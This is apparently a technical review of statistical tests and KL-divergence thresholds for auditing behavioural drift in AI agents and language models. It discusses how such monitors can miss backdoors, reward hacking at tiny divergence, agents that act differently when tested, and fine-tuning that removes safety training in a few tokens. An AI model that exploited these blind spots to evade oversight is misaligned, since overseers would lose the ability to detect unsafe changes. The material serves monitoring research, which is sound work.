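These figures assume that the change happens as the test begins. After 1,000 unchanged decisions, an auditor who always bet on 80% will typically have lost 37 nats, and would need about 900 decisions from the changed agent to recover them and reach the threshold. Farran avoids this by spreading the initial wealth over every possible starting time, so that a bet starting at decision t gets a share of 1/(t(t+1)). A bet starting at decision 1,000 must then grow by a factor of about 20 million, or 16.8 nats, which takes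 about 380 decisions.

Farran's monitor checks whether a forecasting model's stated probabilities still match events. It learns how to bet from all its past data, so a longer stable history can delay its detection of a change. It also compares each observation with every earlier one, including those since the change, so the signal fades if the monitor does not raise an alarm in time. Betting against a frozen reference policy avoids this fading.

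Li's anchor test uses the same principle. It raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams and detected a switch to a more lenient grading model in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, had similarly few false alarms but detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. CUSUM is still a good choice for routine monitoring, where a false alarm every few months does little harm.

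### An auditing test with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, apply betting to a model that the auditor can reach only through an API. The auditor sends each new prompt to both the baseline model and the current one. A scoring program rates one behaviour in each reply from 0 to 1, for example how toxic it is. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, then looks for any difference between the two sets of scores. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, the betting score for one prompt is

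$$S = \frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The auditor multiplies these scores together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. The network's output is strictly between −½ and ½, so S is positive. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor accepts, and dividing by e^ε ensures that small differences do not raise the product on average.

The tolerance applies to the "neural net distance", the largest difference between the two models' average φ over all allowed networks. If this distance is at most ε, the average S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the 5% guarantee holds. The distance is never larger than the total variation between the scores. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance above ε therefore implies a KL divergence above 2ε² nats, but a small distance sets no upper limit on KL.

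Richter and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each on unsafe replies to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. They ran the test 48 times on each version, with zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, drawn from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. The test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

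The false-positive experiment compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, in 24 tests of up to 4,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in the 24 tests. Even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as writing code or classifying text, and checked whether its toxicity had changed. The lowest tolerance was 0.0038, their estimate of the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with the temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.2, the nucleus sampling limit lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, and the maximum length raised from 100 to 250 tokens. These sampling settings can greatly affect the KL divergence of whole replies, but the toxicity scores barely changed. At this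 tolerance, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time, using up to 4,000 prompts. It flagged fewer as the tolerance rose towards 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less.

For one of the five models, the test raised three alarms in 24 runs at two tolerances above the estimated distance. The paper puts the chance of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so the result is not very surprising.

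In the translation example, a developer wants an alarm only if quality changes by more than it would with a different prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. The test used the corresponding distance, 0.0072, as its tolerance. It then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts. This was an easy case because the two models differ greatly in translation quality.

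The estimated distance depends on the amount of data. For two of the heavily fine-tuned models, it was still rising after the researchers had used the whole prompt collection. They therefore averaged the distances found by two networks, one trained on a single batch and the other on nearly a full test's data. Setting a tolerance from a harmless change is still sensible, but a tolerance of 0.0038 from a test with one batch size and prompt limit can't simply be reused in a test with different settings.

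The test can also miss changes well above its tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that it eventually detects any change above the tolerance if the network finds bets that keep the wealth growing, but sometimes no such bets exist. For example, suppose the office agent scores 1 when it asks and 0 when it goes ahead, and the rate of asking falls from 90% to 80%. The neural net distance can be almost 0.1, but even the best possible bet increases log wealth by only 0.020 per pair of replies before the tolerance is subtracted. With a tolerance of 0.05, the wealth therefore shrinks even though the change is almost twice the tolerance.

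Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a hidden trigger phrase sets off the bad behaviour. If none of the 4,000 prompts contains the trigger, the scores will not reveal the backdoor. The test also needs a reliable scoring program, which may not exist for a behaviour such as deception.

### A windowed detector that misses more than claimed

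A formula for the chance that a windowed KL detector misses a drift would help an auditor choose the window. Mishra (2026), in *Personalization as a Game*, gives one in a paper about drug companies' marketing to doctors. The detector compares a doctor's last W responses with a model's predictions and raises an alarm when the plug-in KL exceeds a threshold τ. If the true divergence is δ, the proof claims

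$$P(\text{miss}) \le e^{-W(\delta - \tau)}$$

With δ = 0.04 and τ = 0.02, 150 responses should be enough to keep the chance of a miss below 5%.

The claim is wrong because KL divergences cannot be subtracted in this way. The proof cites Sanov's theorem, which concerns the probability that a sample looks very different from its source. A miss happens when the observed frequencies r fall within τ of the reference, so the correct bound depends on how far the nearest such r is from the true policy π:

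$$P(\text{miss}) \le e^{-W I}, \qquad I = \min_{r:\, \mathrm{KL}(r \| \pi_0) \le \tau} \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi)$$

For small drifts, KL behaves like a squared distance. The true policy is then at a distance proportional to √δ from the reference, and the no-alarm region extends to √τ, so the exponent is

$$I \approx (\sqrt{\delta} - \sqrt{\tau})^2$$

In the example, this is (0.2 − 0.1414)², or 0.0034, instead of 0.02. The bound therefore needs about 870 responses instead of 150, nearly six times as many. The ratio is the same for any small drift when τ is half of δ, as in Mishra's proof.

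The claim fails in the permission example. An agent that used to ask for permission 90% of the time and now asks 80.55% of the time has drifted by 0.04 nats. With a window of 150 decisions and a threshold of 0.02, the detector misses this change about 17% of the time, more than three times the claimed maximum. Reducing the miss rate to 5% takes roughly 480 decisions, fewer than the 870 given by the corrected bound, which is also conservative.

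Mishra's final theorem replaces the exponent with δ²/(2 ln K), where K is the number of response types. For small drifts, this bound is weak enough to hold despite the error, but it has little practical use. With five response types and a drift of 0.04 nats, it requires about 6,000 responses. The theorem also doesn't account for false alarms. With five response types and a window of 150 responses, an unchanged agent would exceed the threshold of 0.02 about 20% of the time.

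## What the size of the divergence says about behaviour

A divergence above the noise floor and the no-change cutoff shows that a policy has changed, but not whether the change matters, for example because the agent has lost a skill, learned to game a score or become more willing to do harm. KL divergence is a fairly good guide to lost skills when the models started from the same point and trained on the same task. It is a much poorer guide to gamed scores and harmful behaviour, where the divergence can be tiny for a serious change and huge for a trivial one.

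### Forgotten skills

A model that trains on a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and receives a reward when they are correct. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. Neither method included a KL penalty. Both reached similar scores on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning reduced performance on the old ones much less.

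To explain the difference, they looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. This takes hundreds of training runs, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting by its loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained in a quadratic fit.

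| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The divergence here is measured on the digits and the forgetting on the clothing. This would be useful to an auditor, who could measure drift on the agent's current work and get a warning about the loss of skills that nobody is testing. Forward KL may predict forgetting best because it grows when a policy stops doing things it used to do, but its lead over reverse KL is too small to settle which direction to use.

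Divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so some correlation would appear even if they were otherwise unrelated. The roughly 500 measurements for each method are also not independent, because they come from at most 60 combinations of settings and include snapshots from partway through training. Shared growth can't fully explain the correlation, though, because the distance the weights move also grows during training, and it predicted forgetting poorly.

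The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately changed the divergence. For each digit, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the labels with the wrong parity and rescaled the rest, which gives the closest distribution that always has the right parity. A network trained to copy these distributions forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. So the link between divergence and forgetting seems to be more than a correlation, at least in a network this small.

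For the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also say they don't know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Two studies with weaker correlations

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the link between forgetting and KL was weaker. They trained two small language models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Each model learned each task in three ways: by copying its own correct answers, by copying a larger model's answers, and by reinforcement learning. They measured the average accuracy lost on other tasks. Each cell in the table gives the forward KL, followed by the loss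 in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Copying its own answers | Copying a larger model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
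| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation across these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line through them would explain only 27% of the variation. One run with a KL of 70.6 lost no points, while another with a KL of 3.0 lost 14.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) ran a similar check on models learning from two sets of documents, one of invented news and one biomedical. For two models, it correlated the average KL per token on the training data with the loss of skill in following instructions and in mathematics.

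| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, so the models that diverged more tended to forget less. But Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each correlation comes from only six trained models. With six points, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to pass the usual 5% test, and none of these does. These results can therefore neither overturn nor confirm the finding in *RL's Razor*.

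### What would reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from pooling different tasks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the supervised runs have KL values between about 800 and 1,250 on arithmetic and below 50 on knowledge, although the average loss was similar for the two tasks. The paper doesn't state the unit, but values above 1,000 are only plausible as totals for whole replies, which grow with reply length. If we compare each run only with others for the same model and task, and use the logarithm of the KL, the correlation rises from 0.52 to 0.80. *RL's Razor* had its best fit in the image experiment, where every run started from the same network and used the same task.

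Even this higher correlation comes mostly from the difference between reinforcement learning and copying. Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in all six rows of the table. Between the two kinds of copying, the one with the higher KL lost more in only two of the six rows, so in these runs KL didn't reliably predict which kind would lose more.

One unusual training method may explain the negative correlation in the biomedical results, which come from a sample of six. For both models, instruction following fell furthest when the model trained on its own rewordings of the documents. Llama's score fell from 85.25 to 75.30 in that run but did not change after plain fine-tuning on the original documents. A model already assigns high probability to its own wording, so training on it probably changed the model's probabilities less, even though instruction following fell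 more.

A better test would train dozens of language models from one starting point on one task, using several methods and a wide range of training strengths. It would estimate the forward KL of whole replies in the same way each time and check whether all the methods fall on one curve, as they did for the image network. An owner with a long release history can run a smaller version by plotting each release's KL from a common reference against its scores on old skills. The result would apply only to that agent, and figures from another company's model, or from the same model on another task, are not comparable.

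Even an accurate curve wouldn't show which skills are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared pretrained models with their finished versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The skills that had gained most from this further training fell most after plain fine-tuning on news, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 for the four models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, fell from 49.85 to 24.47 in mathematics but only from 53.69 to 52.25 on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. An auditor who still has the pretrained model can test for this by checking whether the agent's divergence from it falls while the divergence from the approved release rises.

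Penalising KL does not reliably prevent forgetting. In the news experiments, the smallest Qwen model scored 37.24 in mathematics before training, 23.87 after training without a penalty, and 36.18 after training with one. With Llama, the instruction-following score was slightly lower with the penalty (64.87) than with plain fine-tuning (68.11). Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of their runs.

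### Over-optimised rewards

Many updates come from training against a proxy, such as a reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built one reward to serve as the real goal and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the original policy's replies. They trained on the proxy and used the KL from the original policy to measure how much optimisation had taken place. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the result as roughly a downward-opening parabola, with the real reward rising to a peak and then falling.

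Two policies at different distances from the start can therefore be equally good, one before the peak in quality and the other past it. KL alone doesn't show which side of the peak a policy is on. The location of the peak also depends on the quality of the proxy and the training method. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, resetting the reference sometimes beat the best fixed penalty, and a genuine improvement could move an agent as far as a reward hack did.

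The owner needs a second measure of quality that was not used in training to detect over-optimisation. If the training score keeps rising with KL while people's ratings of a random sample of replies level off or fall, the policy has probably passed its peak quality. Plotting both measures against KL makes it possible to compare runs that took different numbers of training steps.

### Large gains in a mistaken score at a tiny divergence

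*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for some scores, over-optimisation can happen even while the KL stays small. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their proof writes the score as the true value of a reply plus an error. It then assumes that the errors make the score heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not rare enough. Formally, the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then copy the reference almost all the time and, with a small probability c/t, give one of the replies that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more, because the probability is c/t and the score is at least t. The cost in KL is roughly

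$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

where F̄(t) is the probability that a reply from the reference scores above t. The table shows the cost of raising the average by about 10. In the heavy-tailed case F̄(t) is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t).

| Extreme score t | How often the policy gives such replies | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
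| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the more extreme the replies, the less KL divergence the policy needs to raise its average score. In the last row, the policy differs from the reference in only one reply out of 100,000, so the true value of its work has hardly changed, yet its average score is up by 10 or more. With the light tail, raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

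If an agent used to make a £1 million mistake once in a billion decisions and now does so once in 100,000, its expected loss rises by about £10 per decision, even though the divergence is only 0.00008 nats. A small KL therefore gives little assurance about the average of a quantity with no upper limit, such as money lost. A score that runs from 0 to 1 is safer, because its average can't change by more than the total variation distance.

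Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores in practice. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model but ambiguous on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so unlikely that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

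The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training on an ordinary reward with a KL penalty will more often raise the reward and the KL together. They worry more about training that holds the KL fixed, because the policy can then keep raising its score only by making the rare errors more extreme or by giving up quality elsewhere.

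Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. If the error is also independent of the true value, training with a weak enough penalty raises both the error and the value. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the score. This function is the product of one factor for the error and another for the value, so good replies gain probability whatever the errors are. In practice, though, errors probably depend on the reply's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre replies have errors, with an average error of zero. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre replies whose errors happen to be large and positive, and none of the best replies. They suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Better reward models may reduce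 the problem, but it cannot be detected by monitoring the KL.

### A reference that imitates someone else

Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection, about the reference. A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training text. A small KL divergence from that model does not imply a small divergence from what those people would do, though developers may hope it does.

Suppose human staff never delete a customer's file. Their records can't rule out deletion entirely, so a model trained on them gives it a probability of 1%. An agent under audit also deletes files 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the staff's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model imitates the staff closely. But the agent's divergence from the staff is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something they never do. Imitation training makes KL(staff‖model)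 small and the constraint on the agent makes KL(agent‖model) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖staff).

Their main theorem makes the problem worse for very capable agents. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of what people do and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any explanation, there is a slightly longer one under which people behave the same until some new kind of event and then pursue the agent's reward at any cost. If that kind of event has never happened, the records cannot tell the two explanations apart. Let Δ be the number of extra bits that the longer explanation needs. The imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, so an agent that waits for the event and then follows it pays at most

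$$\mathrm{KL} \le \Delta \ln 2$$

This limit applies to all the agent's future actions combined. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats. The office agent that drifted by 30 nats per episode, almost all of it through wording, would exceed it in three episodes. A limit on total drift that is high enough to allow ordinary rewording could therefore also allow a complete change of conduct after an unfamiliar event.

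More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. They also argue that limiting total variation would be worse than limiting KL, even if the imitation were perfect. A total variation limit of 1% lets a policy assign 1% of its probability to something people never do, which would make the reverse KL infinite.

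The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, which no real model is, and it would matter less if real models did not favour simple explanations in the same way. Cohen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. They found that the original model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and that the trained policy exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and they accept that the experiment does not confirm that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they have no practical version to test.

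The objection has less force when the reference is a release that passed evaluation, since the audit then compares the agent with the system that the testers ran. But the testers saw only the actions that the release took in their tests. The release also gave probability to thousands of actions it did not take, and a small reverse KL is compatible with the agent now taking some of them in situations nobody tested. A small divergence therefore gives the least assurance in unfamiliar situations. An auditor can get more assurance by running the reference in a few unusual situations and checking which harmful actions it gives appreciable probability.

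### Change concentrated in a few tokens

A serious change can also look small because it affects only a few tokens of each reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained models from two open families, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the versions that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave both versions the same 330 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, and computed the KL between the versions' next-token probabilities at every position of each answer. In both families, the KL was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

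The first words matter so much because they largely determine the rest of the reply. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama model rarely started a refusal on its own, but it could usually continue one. When Qi and colleagues made it start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

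Fine-tuning can reverse the safety training in the same few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples and measured its KL divergence from the original during training. After six updates, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the divergence was again largest at the start of the reply. Those two rates imply a divergence of at least 3.3 nats in the decision to comply. If nothing else had changed, that would average about 0.01 nats per token over a reply of 325 tokens, the length of one refusal quoted in the paper. The office agent's drift had the same per-token average, but it consisted mostly of rewording.

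*SafeSteer* (2026) likewise reports that the safeguards of a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are concentrated in its first few output tokens. But other methods spread the change more widely:

- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and fades afterwards.
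- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety. Its divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety-related prompts and is low on general ones.
- *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) does not retrain the model but improves an initial response over repeated rounds. After the last round, the divergence between the improved and initial responses is around 5 at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones.

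A sustained divergence shows that the change in behaviour extends through the reply. The last two papers present it as evidence that safety goes deeper than the opening words, but a model trained to be harmful from beginning to end would produce the same pattern. Judging whether the change made the model safer requires examining the replies. The contrast between prompts in *SAVeR²* is more informative, because it shows that the change is largest in the situations the developers meant to affect.

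For an audit, it makes sense to plot the average divergence at each token position as well as report the total. In a tool-using agent, the important token may come hundreds of tokens into the reply, so it also helps to align the replies at the point where the agent names a tool. Averages at late positions need careful reading because they include only the replies that run that long. If refusals are short, the model will have complied in most of the replies that reach position 400.

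The average divergence can also be small when behaviour has changed a lot in only a few situations, or when small shifts in actions add up to a large change in the states the agent visits, as in the cliff-road example. A policy may act differently when it detects a test, so a divergence that is small on test prompts may be larger in ordinary use.

### Large divergence from harmless changes

Suppose the office agent used to open 99% of its emails with "Hello" and 1% with "Hi", and an update swaps the two frequencies. The reverse KL is 4.5 nats per email, although customers are unlikely to care. If the agent instead went from asking permission 90% of the time to never asking, the reverse KL would be only 2.3 nats. The greeting gets the higher figure because the old policy used "Hi" only 1% of the time, whereas it already skipped asking permission 10% of the time.

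Models often have strong formatting habits. *SafeSteer* compared log-probabilities to find the tokens that matter most for safety. On replies that the original model wrote without safety steering, this method selected mostly line breaks. An auditor who ranks tokens by their contribution to the divergence may get a similar list, and should check the tokens that aren't formatting before concluding that nothing important has changed.

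In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic run, the trained model moved far from its baseline, to a KL of 70.6, without an average loss on other tasks. The change was more than rewording, since the model was learning to solve the puzzles, but the size of the KL was not a useful warning of harm.

A change that looks harmless on one task may still reduce performance on others. In the digit experiment, a network could spread its answers over the five even digits or answer 0 for every even number, with the same accuracy. Switching from the first to the second is a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Yet among networks that answered correctly, those that moved furthest also lost the most ability to classify clothing. If fine-tuning has changed an agent's style a lot, it is worth rerunning the old skill tests even when its replies still seem fine.

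To see how much of a divergence is only style, the auditor can pass both policies' replies through the same rewriting program, which puts them into plain sentences with a standard layout. Like grouping actions under labels, this never increases the true divergence. If a classifier can still tell the rewritten replies apart, the policies differ in some way that the rewriting didn't remove, such as a missing request for permission. The program may also remove differences that matter, such as a ruder tone or a missing warning, so a low result after rewriting doesn't prove that the change was harmless, and someone still has to read a sample of the original replies.

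## Setting a threshold for negligible drift

A small divergence can hide a serious change, and a large one can come from a new greeting, so the owner has to decide how much drift to accept and in which decisions. People call drift "negligible" in three different senses:

- the audit did not detect it;
- it lies within the normal variation of an unchanged system;
- it is too small to affect anything the owner cares about.

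An auditor has good reason to leave the agent alone only if the drift has no consequences. Failing to detect a drift is not enough, because detection depends on how much data the auditor collected. In the five-action example, percentages that were inconclusive over 100 decisions would have been clear evidence of a change over 2,000.

If a provider's servers become less consistent, normal variation increases. This raises the noise floor and makes a threshold tied to it more lenient, even though larger drift is no more acceptable than before. The noise floor is still useful as a lower limit for the threshold, because nobody can check whether drift stays within a threshold below it.

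A threshold based on normal variation can also be badly wrong if the calibration does not match the audit. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tracks an agent's written reasoning with a distance between text embeddings, not KL, and sets its alarm threshold by resampling data from a healthy agent. It accepts false alarms in 5%, 1% or 10% of monitoring windows, depending on the agent's tier. In one tier, the reference has 500 samples and the live window has 100. A threshold calibrated by splitting the reference data in half ignored this difference and flagged a healthy agent about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

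### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary drift test checks for evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed, and with little data it seldom finds any. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, warns against reading such a result as evidence of no drift, because its value depends on the test's chance of detecting the smallest change that matters. With very large samples, the test flags trivial differences, so *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) proposes measuring the size of the effect instead.

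An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by treating drift as non-negligible until the data show otherwise. The auditor chooses a threshold τ before seeing the data, computes a 95% upper confidence limit on the divergence, and calls the drift negligible only if this limit is below τ.

Suppose the office agent decides 500 times a week whether to ask permission. The reference policy goes ahead without asking 10% of the time, or 50 times a week, and the owner would accept up to 75 times, or 15%. A rise from 10% to 15% gives a reverse KL of 0.0122 nats, which becomes the threshold. The table shows two audits in which the agent asked 88% of the time.

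| | 100 decisions | 2,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reverse KL | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| No-change cutoff | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Highest plausible rate of going ahead | 18.7% | 13.3% |
| Upper limit on the reverse KL | 0.034 | 0.0054 |
| Has the audit detected a change? | No | Yes |
| Has it shown that the change is negligible? | No | Yes |

Only the large audit found a change, but it also showed that the change is acceptable, while the small audit cannot rule out an unacceptable one.

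To get the upper limit on the KL divergence, the auditor uses the counts to compute an exact binomial confidence interval for the rate of going ahead, puts each end of the interval into the KL formula, and keeps the larger result. With more than two actions, they search for the largest KL divergence among all the policies that could plausibly have produced the counts. An auditor with both policies' probabilities can instead resample the situations and use the upper end of the resulting interval.

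The usual shortcut, adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimate, can fail badly when drift is small. Ba gives this interval but points out that it shrinks to a single point when the two distributions are equal. If the agent asks exactly 90 times in 100, matching the baseline, the estimated divergence and its standard error are both zero. The shortcut therefore gives an upper bound of zero from 100 decisions, although the agent could be going ahead without asking 16.4% of the time, a divergence of 0.019 nats.

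The number of decisions an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold. If the agent has not changed, about 280 decisions give the auditor an 80% chance of showing that it goes ahead less than 15% of the time. For the same chance of showing that it goes ahead less than 11% of the time, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.0005 nats, the auditor needs about 5,900 decisions.

### Turning a tolerated change into a threshold

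The threshold of 0.0122 nats came from one named action. To cover outcomes that nobody has named, the owner can use Pinsker's inequality, which Qian and colleagues credit to Pinsker (1964). Its limit on total variation applies to the change in any event's probability, and also to the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

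An owner who can tolerate a change of t in every such outcome should therefore set the threshold at 2t². A tolerance of five percentage points gives a threshold of 0.005 nats, and one point gives 0.0002. The five-point threshold is stricter than 0.0122 because it must cover actions that the reference policy took half the time as well as those it took 10% of the time.

*TMS* (2026), a paper on training language models without much forgetting, applies this idea to test scores. It takes a fixed set of prompts and any score from 0 to 1, such as whether an answer is correct. Its theorem says that fine-tuning changes the average score by at most the average, over prompts, of

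$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))}$$

where x is the prompt and the KL is for the whole reply. The bound is correct but twice as high as it needs to be. The proof allows the score to change by twice the total variation distance, whereas a score between 0 and 1 can change by no more than the distance itself.

Taking the square root of each prompt's KL before averaging can make the bound much tighter. Suppose the policies agree on 99% of prompts and diverge by 1 nat on the other 1%. The average KL is 0.01 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a behaviour to change by up to 7.1 percentage points. Averaging the square roots instead lowers this limit to 0.7 points. An auditor who has kept a separate KL for each prompt can use this version without further measurements.

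At 2 nats, Pinsker's limit reaches 100 percentage points and no longer rules anything out. The version in *TMS* reaches that point at 0.5 nats. The office agent has drifted by 5 nats per reply, too far for either limit to be informative about its replies as a whole. The auditor has to apply the inequality to coded decisions instead, where the divergence is small enough. *TMS* uses its theorem to explain why KL predicts forgetting, but an upper bound cannot show that a model with a large KL has forgotten anything.

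### Many decisions and many releases

A threshold for one decision may be too lenient for a task that contains many. If the policy drifts by at most δ nats per decision on average, the chain rule limits the divergence of N decisions to Nδ. Applying Pinsker's inequality to this total gives

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{N\delta}{2}}$$

With a threshold δ of 0.0001 nats per decision, the probability of any outcome of a 100-decision task can change by at most 7.1 percentage points. A threshold of 0.00025 nats per decision limits the change to five points for a 20-decision task. For the reverse KL, δ must be averaged over the situations that the current policy reaches, not those in last year's logs.

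A related bound grows faster with the number of decisions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, train language agents to search for evidence by returning to a saved decision and trying an alternative. They need to know how much the result could change once the policy has moved on. If the two policies' total variation distance is at most ε in every reachable situation, the expected final score over L decisions changes by at most

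$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L \le L\varepsilon$$

The bound from Meng and colleagues is the weaker of the two when the auditor knows only the KL. A limit of 0.0001 nats gives an ε of 0.0071, so over 100 decisions their bound allows the expected score to change by up to 51 points, compared with 7.1 under the other bound. But their bound is better when the auditor can measure total variation directly and it is very small. If the total variation is 0.0001 at every decision, the expected score can change by at most one point over 100 decisions.

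Pinsker's inequality also gives a correct way to combine the figures from successive releases, which auditors can't do by adding KL divergences. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so it can be added. *MMLA* (2026) uses this to show that if update i has a KL of at most κᵢ from the version before it, the total variation from the original is at most

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tfrac{\kappa_i}{2}}$$

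The robot controller moved 0.005 nats in each of ten releases. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance for each release at 0.05, and these bounds add up to 0.5. The true distance was 0.38. Adding the ten KL values before applying the inequality would have given 0.16, which is far too low.

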